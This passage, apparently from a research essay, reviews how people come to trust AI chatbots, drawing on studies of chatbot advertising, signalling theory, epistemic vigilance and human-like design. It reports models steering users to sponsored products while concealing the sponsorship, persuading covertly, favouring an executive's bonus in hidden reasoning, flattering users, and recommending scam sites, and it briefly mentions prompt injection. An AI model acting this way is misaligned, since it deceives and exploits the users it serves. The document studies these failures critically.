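In *GenAI Advertising*, an early experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people chatbots that either carried no advertisements or included product mentions in their answers, with or without a "Sponsored" label. About half of those who had the label did not notice it. With the better of the two models, GPT-4o, people rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. When they learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative. Each version had only about 30 users, and the models are now old.

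A larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), tested whether advertising of this kind changes what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a random fifth of which they had secretly designated as "sponsored". Some readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and handled sponsored books in one of four ways. Afterwards, readers who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and readers who had noticed nothing scored zero.

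| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

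Switching from search to chat made no statistically significant difference by itself. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the models' persuasiveness, not the conversational format, which would count against Schneier's emphasis on the interface. However, no group saw persuasive descriptions on a search page, so the study did not test whether the same sales talk would have worked as well without a conversation.

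The chatbots described sponsored books at length and in glowing terms, and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added caveats. They rarely invented facts to persuade people. Disparaging the alternatives predicted readers' choices better than praise did, although the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally. Labeling the sponsored books made no significant difference to what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels showed which books were sponsored but didn't help readers see the chatbot's reasoning as a sales pitch.

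It is less clear that the readers lost anything. When offered a dollar in place of their book, readers the chatbot had tried to persuade kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points among readers who had faced persuasion and hardly at all among those who had used search. Sponsored books were also no worse on average than the rest, because the sponsorship was random.

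In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that the company running them earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested, without insisting, that they favour those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often when the user seemed well off. In a test of disclosure, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time, so a model that seldom favours a sponsor may still not disclose the sponsorship when it does. Because the researchers wrote the instructions, the results show how models respond to a nudge from a company, but not whether any company has given its chatbot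 such instructions.

Users have a partial defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and got similar results, but a request of about thirty tokens for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations. The woman could ask for a table of paracetamol prices, but she would first have to suspect that she needed one.

A chatbot's loyalty can also be divided when no advertiser is involved. In a case from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model advised a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and closing a research programme would save $75,000. The model worked this out in reasoning that the recipient did not see. It then recommended closing the programme, citing the lead chemist's departure and pressure on margins. Someone who read only the recommendation would not have known that the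 bonus had come up, though the paper does not conclude that the model recognised a conflict of interest and hid it.

### Reputation and competition

Schneier partly agrees that companies will behave well because they need customers. He says that companies are only as immoral as the law and their reputations allow. In his 2026 essay, he also grants that being trustworthy can set an AI company apart from its rivals, especially if it relies on subscriptions. Users do seem to care how companies behave. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

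But reputation only protects customers if they find out what a company has done, and most readers in the book experiment never noticed the persuasion. Volkswagen's customers could not tell by driving that their cars were rigged to pass emissions tests. Outside researchers can do some of the checking, and findings like the wide gap between Grok and Claude could help people choose. But the researchers would need to test the products as sold, including any instructions each company has added. Competition can also make good conduct harder, since a company that refuses advertising may have to charge for something its rivals give away.

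### When outsiders manipulate the answers

A company can also fail its users when it has nothing to gain. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a study by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as fake copies of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of the answers containing a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, and only 9% warned the shopper away. Landymore also describes a BBC journalist who easily got ChatGPT to repeat to other people his made-up claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater.

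Schneier's 2025 revision of *AI and Trust* gives this problem much more space than the original did. He calls it a problem of integrity, meaning that data should be correct and complete from collection to use. He mentions Russian efforts to manipulate the data on which models train. Another method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model cannot distinguish them from legitimate data. Good motives do not protect a company against these attacks. If the woman asks where to buy paracetamol online and the chatbot sends her to a fake pharmacy, the company may not have wanted that any more than she did. In Manzini and colleagues' terms, it has failed in competence, not alignment.

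### Schneier's remedies

Schneier thinks it is government's job to create social trust, as it does by inspecting restaurants and enforcing contracts. He wants laws that require openness about how AI systems are trained and what biases they have, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He thinks these duties should fall on the companies that control AI systems, because treating the system as the responsible party would repeat the category error.

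The 2023 version also proposes data fiduciaries. The law requires doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' best interests because they need unusual access to their clients' affairs, and Schneier wants a similar duty for whoever holds our data. This duty would help if a chatbot used what it knew about a customer's income to decide whether to offer her the expensive flight. It would help less if the chatbot recommended the expensive flight to everyone, unless the duty covered advice as well as data. The 2025 version drops the proposal and calls instead for minimum security standards and limits on how far AI systems may spy on and manipulate people. The book experiment suggests that such limits would have to go beyond labels. Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from commercial goals and having independent auditors inspect chatbots' hidden instructions.

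Finally, Schneier wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build public AI models that are accountable to the public as well as the market. He intends them to counterbalance corporate AI rather than replace it. A public model would not have to please advertisers, but a government has its own interests, and someone asking about an election might have more reason to distrust a government than an airline. A public model would also need the same protection against fake shops as a commercial chatbot, because it would draw on the same websites.

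## Why do the signs of a trustworthy person say less about an AI system?

The woman with the headache can't inspect the company behind the chatbot. She sees only its answer, and she judges it much as she would judge a stranger's. The answer is clear and friendly, and it deals with exactly what she asked. If a pharmacist had given the same answer, those qualities would be some reason to trust it. Whether they are a reason to trust the chatbot depends on why they are informative in people.

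### Signs and mimics

In "Trust in Signs" (2001), Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta started from the fact that people can't see directly whether someone is honest or knows what he is talking about, so they infer it from features they can see. In one example, a traveller in a departure lounge needs someone to watch his bag while he posts a letter. He picks a woman with a tweed jacket and a shooting stick because he assumes that people who look like that don't steal luggage. His assumption may be mere prejudice, or she may be a thief who has dressed that way to seem trustworthy.

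Bacharach and Gambetta called such a thief a mimic, meaning someone who deliberately displays the sign of a quality she lacks. Mimics favour signs that are easy to copy. A smile takes almost no effort, whether an uncle smiles because he is kind or because he is wicked and wants to look kind.

A sign separates honest people from mimics perfectly when, given what each stands to gain, it is worth displaying for honest people but not for mimics. Few signs are that good. A taxi driver in a dangerous city learns little from a passenger's smile or the cross on his necklace, because a robber can smile and wear a cross too. The driver learns more if he recognizes the passenger or sees him come out of a respectable building. He may also look for several signs at once, since faking them all is harder.

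A sign that is hard to fake is called a costly signal. *How online misinformation works* (2025) repeats the standard example, the peacock's tail. A huge tail uses up energy and attracts predators, so only a fit peacock can survive with one. The name is slightly misleading, because the sign has to be hard to produce only for those who would fake it. A pharmacist can easily explain the danger of mixing ibuprofen and warfarin, but an impostor would need years of study to answer customers' questions as well as she does.

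A false signal can also bring a penalty later, if others expose it. Some male sparrows have markings that signal their ability to win fights. A weak bird with the same markings would risk fights he could not win. A lawyer who cites a precedent takes a similar risk, so a judge can usually assume that the case exists. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in which attorneys submitted precedents that an AI system had made up. A US federal court sanctioned the attorneys, but the system had nothing to lose.

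Even warmth can take a person effort, whereas a chatbot can add a kind sentence to every answer without any. In *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), people made short videos of themselves for strangers, who then decided whether to send them money. The strangers were more willing to send money to people whose smiles looked genuine, and people playing for higher stakes smiled more convincingly. This suggests that a convincing smile takes effort, but it does not show that the smile is a sign of honesty, since a greedy person also tries harder when there is more to gain.

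### How much fluency is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a sign can tell us. Suppose the woman consults an adviser who has a 50% chance of knowing the answer. Suppose also that 90% of people who know an answer speak fluently, and so do 30% of people who don't know, because some people bluff well. Out of 100 such advisers, 50 know the answer, and 45 of those speak fluently. Another 50 don't know, and 15 of those speak fluently. So 60 advisers are fluent and 45 of the 60 know the answer, which is 75%. As a formula:

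P(knows | fluent) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Hesitation is informative too. Forty of the advisers hesitate and only five of them know the answer, so the chance falls to 12.5%.

Fluency is useful here because it is three times as common among people who know as among people who don't. Suppose that a model has the same 50% chance of being right but writes fluently 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The two figures of 0.99 cancel out, so the chance stays at 50% and the woman learns nothing from the fluency.

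Several signs together can be strong evidence that a person knows the subject. If correct technical vocabulary is also three times as common among people who know, and is independent of fluency, then an adviser who shows both signs has a 90% chance of knowing. The taxi driver's method of looking for several signs at once works this way, but it fails with a model that produces all of them whether or not it is right.

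Real chatbots do much better than 50% on many questions, which changes the size of the mistake. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. Suppose the woman knows that a chatbot gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. A fluent answer should leave her estimate of the risk at 10%. If she weighs its fluency as she would a person's, her estimate falls below 4%.

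Some writers use the label "AI trust paradox" for the related observation that, as models improve, people find it harder to distinguish a true answer from a merely plausible one. This is not much of a paradox, because a better model makes fewer mistakes, but those it still makes look more like correct answers.

Fluency may help people choose which chatbot to use, even if it doesn't show which of a chatbot's answers are right. Early chatbots wrote clumsily and also knew little, so it made sense to prefer one that wrote well. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites research making the general point that judging things by how easy they are to process can work well when that ease goes along with something that matters. But the leading chatbots now all write well, so fluency no longer helps much in choosing between them.

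### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers know things that listeners don't, but their interests seldom match the listeners' exactly, and sometimes lying serves them best. If listeners had no defence, communication would soon stop being worthwhile for them.

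This vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compared it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together, but they also watch everyone's path without realizing it, and become more alert when someone is staggering.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe first and check later, which challenged Sperber and colleagues' account. Gilbert's participants read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. If they were distracted as they saw this, they tended to remember the false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants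 no longer believed them automatically. If Sperber and colleagues are right, a person would be more alert when asking an AI system about warfarin than when asking it for a limerick.

People can be vigilant about both the source of a claim and its content. Ideally they would judge a source's competence and benevolence separately for each topic and occasion, since a friend who is usually reliable about Japanese prints may not be when she is selling one. That takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which can form very quickly. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, people's ratings of a face's trustworthiness after seeing it for a tenth of a second were similar to ratings made with unlimited time.

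People have trouble reading other people, not only machines. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained observers are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, including when the liars are three years old. Three-year-olds do, however, take into account whether an informant has been right before.

People check the content of a claim by comparing it with what they already know. Kubsch points to evidence that this check is automatic. Readers slow down at a claim that contradicts their knowledge, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. The check works as well on a chatbot's text as on a person's. But if the woman knows nothing about blood thinners, a false answer won't contradict anything she knows, and she can judge it only by its source.

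Sperber and colleagues thought the main danger in human communication was dishonesty, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are. A chatbot can state a falsehood confidently without anyone wishing to mislead, and looking for an ulterior motive does not help a user find that kind of error.

### Honest non-signals

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply these ideas to chatbots. Maynard proposes that chatbots may get past epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone, because they have features that people read as signs of trustworthiness. They write fluently, their answers are often helpful, and they have no interests of their own in the human sense. Maynard calls such features honest non-signals. They are honest because the system really has them, and non-signals because they do not carry the information they would carry in a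 person.

People are already skeptical of some claims that are easy to make, such as a seller's claim that his product is the best in the world. Maynard gives three reasons why they may not be as skeptical of a chatbot's answers. First, an advertising slogan clearly takes no expertise to write, but a clear page on drug interactions looks like the work of someone who understands them. Second, a salesman has an obvious reason to exaggerate, whereas a chatbot usually has no visible stake in whether anyone believes it. Third, a slogan is the same for everybody, while the chatbot's answer addresses the woman's own headache and prescription, which would take a person effort.

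References to authority are one sign that can be measured. A person who cites a source invites others to look it up. Biswas and Lin searched hundreds of thousands of saved chatbot answers for phrases that invoked research, experts or other outside authorities, and found them in 31.9% of the answers to which users gave a relevant reply. Only 1.33% of those answers contained a written web address. The saved records may have lost some sources that users saw, but a phrase such as "studies show" evidently does not guarantee that the reader can open a study.

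Bacharach and Gambetta's mimic deliberately imitates the signs of a trustworthy person. A model presumably does not decide to seem knowledgeable, so the word "honest" fits it better than it fits the company. Companies choose how warm their chatbots sound, and preference training can favour the appearance of care whether or not there is any care behind it. The result resembles mimicry even if nobody involved intends to mislead.

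AI systems also seem less free of motives than they did when Maynard published his paper in January 2026. ChatGPT began to show advertisements a month later, and these remind users that somebody is selling something.

### Four ways past vigilance

Maynard describes four mechanisms by which chatbots might weaken vigilance. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-known example is fluency without understanding. People tend to find a statement more credible when it is easy to process, and Maynard cites experiments in which this happened even to people who knew the statement was false. Warnings reduce the effect but do not remove it. The findings are solid, but many of these experiments made statements easy to process by repeating them. Reading a familiar sentence is different from reading a new, well-written one, so the findings may not fully apply to chatbots.

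*Beyond "Made with AI"* provides a more direct test of the problem, which it calls a "fluency trap". When readers had no other signals to go on, they gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so they could not tell the two apart. We would expect this result if fluency had misled them, but also if they simply knew nothing about the subject.

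Warmth and competence are also weaker signs of trustworthiness in a chatbot than in a person. A person who seems warm and competent normally has something to lose by giving bad advice, and a good expert admits where her knowledge ends. Maynard argues that chatbots have nothing at stake and no built-in sense of their limits, so they sound just as sure on subjects where they had little training data as on others.

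He overstates this, since chatbots do sometimes express doubt or decline to answer. In Biswas and Lin's data, when an answer contained expressions of uncertainty, users were somewhat more inclined to ask for support than to dispute it. By the same reasoning as for fluency, though, such expressions are informative only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

Maynard calls another mechanism the delegation of evaluation. The woman might ask the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen, and then ask it whether the warning on the packet applies to her, so that the chatbot supplies both the claim and the check. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also relying on the system that produced the answer to check it. Maynard worries that people who do this often will lose the habit of judging for themselves. He cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored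 lower on critical thinking, but notes that people who dislike critical thinking may use AI more.

The last mechanism is sycophancy. People are wary of flatterers partly because they can often see what the flatterer wants. A chatbot that agrees with its user learned to do so from raters' preferences, so the usual signs of calculation may be missing. There is good evidence that training can produce sycophancy. Maynard also suggests that users are worse at detecting it in a machine than in a person, but this still needs to be tested in an experiment that compares the two.

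Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the whole hypothesis. He begins with a study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, which found that AI systems could change people's political attitudes. But the study measured changes on particular topics over a short time, and people can change their minds because they have heard a good argument. He also claims that even a perfectly accurate chatbot could do harm, because users who got out of the habit of checking it might then fail to check a less accurate source. This worry is coherent, but for now it is a conjecture about how habits spread.

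### Who is most exposed?

Maynard expects people to be more vigilant, and the effect to be weaker, if they have been warned that the system is unreliable or may try to mislead them, if they know they are making an important decision, or if they have repeatedly seen the system make mistakes. The effect should also be weaker for people who know the subject well or compare the answer with other sources. These conditions make the hypothesis easier to test, since finding that warnings and expertise made no difference would count against it.

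The woman with the headache has only one of these protections, her knowledge that bleeding is dangerous. She has no medical training, the pharmacy is closed, and if the chatbot has misled her about medicines before, she may never have found out.

Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users might be more exposed. They tend to use AI more, and for more kinds of work. They may be so confident of spotting errors that they stop looking, or look for the wrong kind. A programmer who catches every faulty line of code could still miss that the chatbot has changed how she thinks about the problem. Someone who works with a chatbot all day may also come to treat its suggestions as her own thoughts. Clever people are also good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Maynard cites research in which people with better numerical skills were more divided along political lines, apparently because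 they used those skills to defend their side.

He labels all of this speculation, and some of it could as easily point the other way, because heavy users see more mistakes and so have more chances to learn from them. Kubsch predicts nearly the reverse for schools. He argues that well-prepared students know more to check an answer against and are more likely to use that knowledge, so giving every student the same AI system would probably widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest. Both could be right if expertise helps people catch factual errors but does little to protect them from subtler influence. *Mata v. Avianca* does not settle the matter, but it shows that professional training doesn't guarantee that people will check, since the attorneys had the expertise to look up the cases and didn't.

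### Explanations without social cues

People relied too much on machines long before chatbots existed. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions even over correct information from elsewhere. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots told interviewers that they would not. If people obey an alert that is neither warm nor eloquent, they might accept a chatbot's answer for the same reasons: they think computers are good at this sort of task, and checking takes time.

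Maynard accepts that automation bias is well established, but he thinks it describes a different failure. A pilot with automation bias knows he is dealing with a machine but fails to check what it tells him. A chatbot user may also know she is dealing with a machine, but her responses to warmth and fluency developed through dealing with people, and they lead her to trust the chatbot as she would trust a person.

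In terms of Bayes' rule, automation bias raises a person's estimate before she reads the answer, because she starts with too high an opinion of computers, while misread cues raise it as she reads. Both can happen to the same person, and either would lead her to take the tablet. To separate them, an experimenter would give people the same answers, right and wrong, in both a friendly conversational style and the style of a machine alert. If people accepted the wrong answers equally often in both styles, there would be little left for Maynard's hypothesis to explain.

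People may also turn to chatbots because they have lost faith in the alternatives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) calls this "deferred trust". Someone who thinks that doctors are biased or careless, for example, may prefer a source that seems neutral. She may be right about doctors, but she would be mistaken to treat their failings as evidence about the chatbot.

There is also evidence that users remain fairly vigilant. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This suggests that users don't stop being vigilant altogether, though Maynard's claim is weaker than that. There is no matching figure for conversations between people, so it is hard to say whether 28.7% is high or low. Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers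 were wrong, so users may have challenged good answers and accepted bad ones. Others may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

### Can people learn?

Over the twentieth century, people learned that advertisers exaggerate, and they taught their children to be suspicious of advertisements. Maynard accepts that much of human vigilance is learned this way and that people may become as suspicious of chatbots' fluency as they are of slogans. Chatbots became widely used only a few years ago, so studies of today's users may describe temporary behavior.

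The comparison with advertising is imperfect, because most people lose little by ignoring all advertisements, while a user who discounted everything a chatbot wrote would lose many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Kubsch borrows a distinction from signal detection theory between a person's criterion, which is how readily she trusts, and her sensitivity, which is how well she tells sound claims from unsound ones. Learning to be suspicious of fluent text changes the criterion. To improve her sensitivity, the woman would need to know more about medicines or have some sign that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

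The same difficulty affects a modest proposal in the abstract of *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a philosophy paper. It defends Nguyen's unquestioning kind of trust in AI systems, provided that the user is disposed to suspend it when signs of malfunction appear. The user doesn't have to look for these signs, because looking for them would be incompatible with trust. This is a sensible way to treat a car, which often rattles before it breaks down, but it protects a chatbot's user less well if a wrong answer about warfarin reads exactly like a right one.

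A record of accuracy does not depend on manner. If a chatbot has correctly answered 95 of 100 representative questions about common medicines, that is good evidence that it will answer the next such question correctly, however it phrases the answer. Three-year-olds already use this kind of evidence, and nothing in Maynard's argument makes it less informative about a machine than about a person.

A good record is a reason to trust a person or system only if it belongs to that same person or system. When a customer returns to a pharmacist who has advised her well for ten years, she recognises his face and knows he is the same man. But a company can keep a chatbot's name and manner while replacing the model underneath, so the chatbot's record may belong to a system that no longer exists.

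A user's own experience is also a poor record of an AI system's accuracy because wrong answers can go unnoticed. If the woman takes a tablet on bad advice and comes to no harm, she will count the advice as correct. Somebody who knows the right answers has to check the system's answers, and then she has to trust the people who publish the results.

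## Which human-like features make people trust an AI system more?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that people treat computers as social actors. In one well-known experiment, people rated a computer's performance more generously when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. This resembles how people soften criticism to someone's face, though the participants denied being polite to a machine. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, mention a recent replication with ordinary desktop computers, which found less of this behaviour and suggested that it depends partly on the technology being new.

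People can be polite to a computer without trusting it. To find out whether a human-like feature raises trust, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a system with the feature and others to one without it, then compare the two groups. They can ask people how much they trust the system, or watch whether people accept its answers, change a decision or stake money on it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have used both methods, and their results conflict.

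### Conversational style

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State University's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The account does not report the size of the effect on credibility.

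Liao and Sundar think the conversational style worked by suppressing the common belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract, they instead credited a sense of social presence, or of being with somebody. Both explanations could be true, but the change suggests that the effect is better established than the reason for it.

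Because every answer was false, the experiment could not show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style might make true claims more credible by the same amount. Participants also only rated the answers and did not have to act on them.

Liao and Sundar also varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw nothing extra, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others saw a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of those with the button had to click it before continuing. Clicking was optional for the rest, and nearly half of them did it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

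Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been doubtful, so this is weaker evidence for the button than it seems. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were more likely to verify information they were sceptical about, and that cues to verify did not make them more likely to check. The compulsory button is a fairer test because people were randomly assigned to it, but McVerry does not report its effect separately.

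Checking also seems to be a habit that only some people have. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which websites 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot's help. Eighty-two people consulted a source other than AI for every question, and 63 did so for none.

### Warmth

That experiment also tested the effect of warmth. It used six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's answers were already on the screen, and three were right and three wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers in a friendly style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and an offer to keep talking at the end.

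When the chatbot was wrong, people who had the warm version had roughly twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.030). For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer, warmth would raise that chance to about 67%. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked other sources.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, with the odds of agreeing about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people a little more inclined to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The analysis also adjusted for opinions people gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard they thought the question was for it. If warmth also changed those opinions, the adjustment would distort the estimate.

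The same three researchers found no such effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside in case the project went wrong, and each participant decided whether to approve this. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and the participant decided again. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether its explanations drew on the participant's job, studies or hobbies, but kept its arguments the same.

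Neither warmth nor personal context detectably changed how much people said they trusted the assistant or what they decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most, as measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding only warmth or only personal context made the drop about seven points smaller, but an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one.

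The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not test either explanation. Another possibility is that the neutral assistant was already quite friendly. Participants rated its warmth 4.49 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one.

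### Competence and empathy

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) included much colder chatbots. The study had 115 participants in the Los Angeles area, with an average age of 21. For about half of them, the researchers instructed a chatbot to show a low, medium or high level of warmth and of competence. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Each participant had two exchanges with each of nine versions and rated every version on seven-point scales.

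| Feature, from lowest to highest level | Change in stated trust | Change in perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 points | No significant change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change | +0.5 |

So a chatbot can seem more trustworthy without seeming more human, and vice versa. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the low and medium levels, and the high level added almost nothing. This may help explain the flood-barrier result. A cold chatbot loses some trust, but most commercial chatbots are already friendly, so making them friendlier may not make people trust them more.

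Competence had by far the largest effect, but the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, and people have good reason to distrust a chatbot that gives poor answers. Competence may also explain the result for cognitive empathy. Raising cognitive empathy from low to high increased people's ratings of it by only 0.3 points, but increased their ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8. People may have trusted the more understanding chatbot because it handled their requests better.

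The participants also encountered all nine versions one after another, which makes differences easier to notice than when someone uses a single chatbot and has nothing to compare it with.

If competence matters this much, a company might try to gain trust by showing more of what its system can do. Mao and colleagues tested this on 270 Reddit users in the United States. Participants saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines next to an assistant that either only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Some also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. All participants then rated the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it had their interests in mind).

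People noticed the extra functions, but the functions did not reliably raise any of the three kinds of trust. The largest estimated effect was on trust in the assistant's ability, about a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.072), so the experiment does not rule out a small effect. The explanation seemed to make the assistant look more benevolent (p = 0.021), but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

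### Human-like design as a whole

Companies usually combine several human-like features in one product. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations in two studies with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it at least somewhat human-like. Everyone used the same chatbot, so this study cannot show how the chatbot's design affected trust.

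The second study varied a chatbot's design for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like chatbot had a human name and icon, wrote informally and replied at an uneven speed. It also expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The least human-like one had a robot icon and kept to the facts. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale.

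Participants then played a trust game for real money. Each received 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI system. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the system decided how much to give back. Someone who trusted it completely would send everything, hoping to get back more than 100. The researchers warned participants that the system was trying to maximise its own points.

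People sent almost the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as 0.2, so the result is evidence that the human-like design made little or no difference to how much people sent. Stated trust did not rise across the whole sample either. People did send the most human-like chatbot more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations, so a company could have a commercial reason to make its chatbot more human-like even if nobody trusted it more.

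Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the human-like design did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. If trust depends mainly on perceived competence, as the Los Angeles experiment suggests, a new name and a friendlier manner should have little effect on trust.

### Why the results differ

Culture may be part of the explanation. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust and their wish to use the system again. In Japan, stated trust fell when the chatbot had a human name, icon and informal style but lacked the warm, sociable behaviour. An average over all six countries could hide opposite effects like these.

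The evidence for this is still thin. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three human-like versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. Each version had only about 100 users in each country, which is too few to detect small effects. Even if the design had no effect anywhere, about five of the 108 comparisons would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers themselves call these country comparisons exploratory.

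The measure of trust probably matters more. Liao and Sundar asked people whether a claim was credible, whereas the trust game measured whether people expected an AI system to share its winnings. The woman with the headache could believe what a chatbot tells her about ibuprofen and still not want to give it her money. A friendly style might therefore make information more credible without changing how people play the trust game.

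Stated trust and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. The researchers suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge it.

Questionnaires can also prompt people to consider ideas they wouldn't have raised themselves. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people in the ten countries how conscious the chatbot was, 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

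Most of these experiments were also short and had low stakes. People read one answer, chatted about food for a few minutes or made a decision about an imaginary city. These experiments don't show how trust develops in someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening for a year. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders during their conversations, and the participants reported greater trust. But everyone had the sliders, so the increase could have come from getting used to the chatbot.

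Answers to different questions in the same survey are often correlated. In the Reddit experiment, people who thought the assistant could do many things also tended to think it intelligent. Yet displaying more functions had only a small effect on how intelligent it seemed, and this effect was not statistically significant after correction. People who found the assistant more like a person also thought it more benevolent, although they had not been shown a more human-like design than anyone else. Someone who simply liked the assistant might have rated it highly on both. A survey correlation between human-likeness and trust therefore cannot show that one causes the other.

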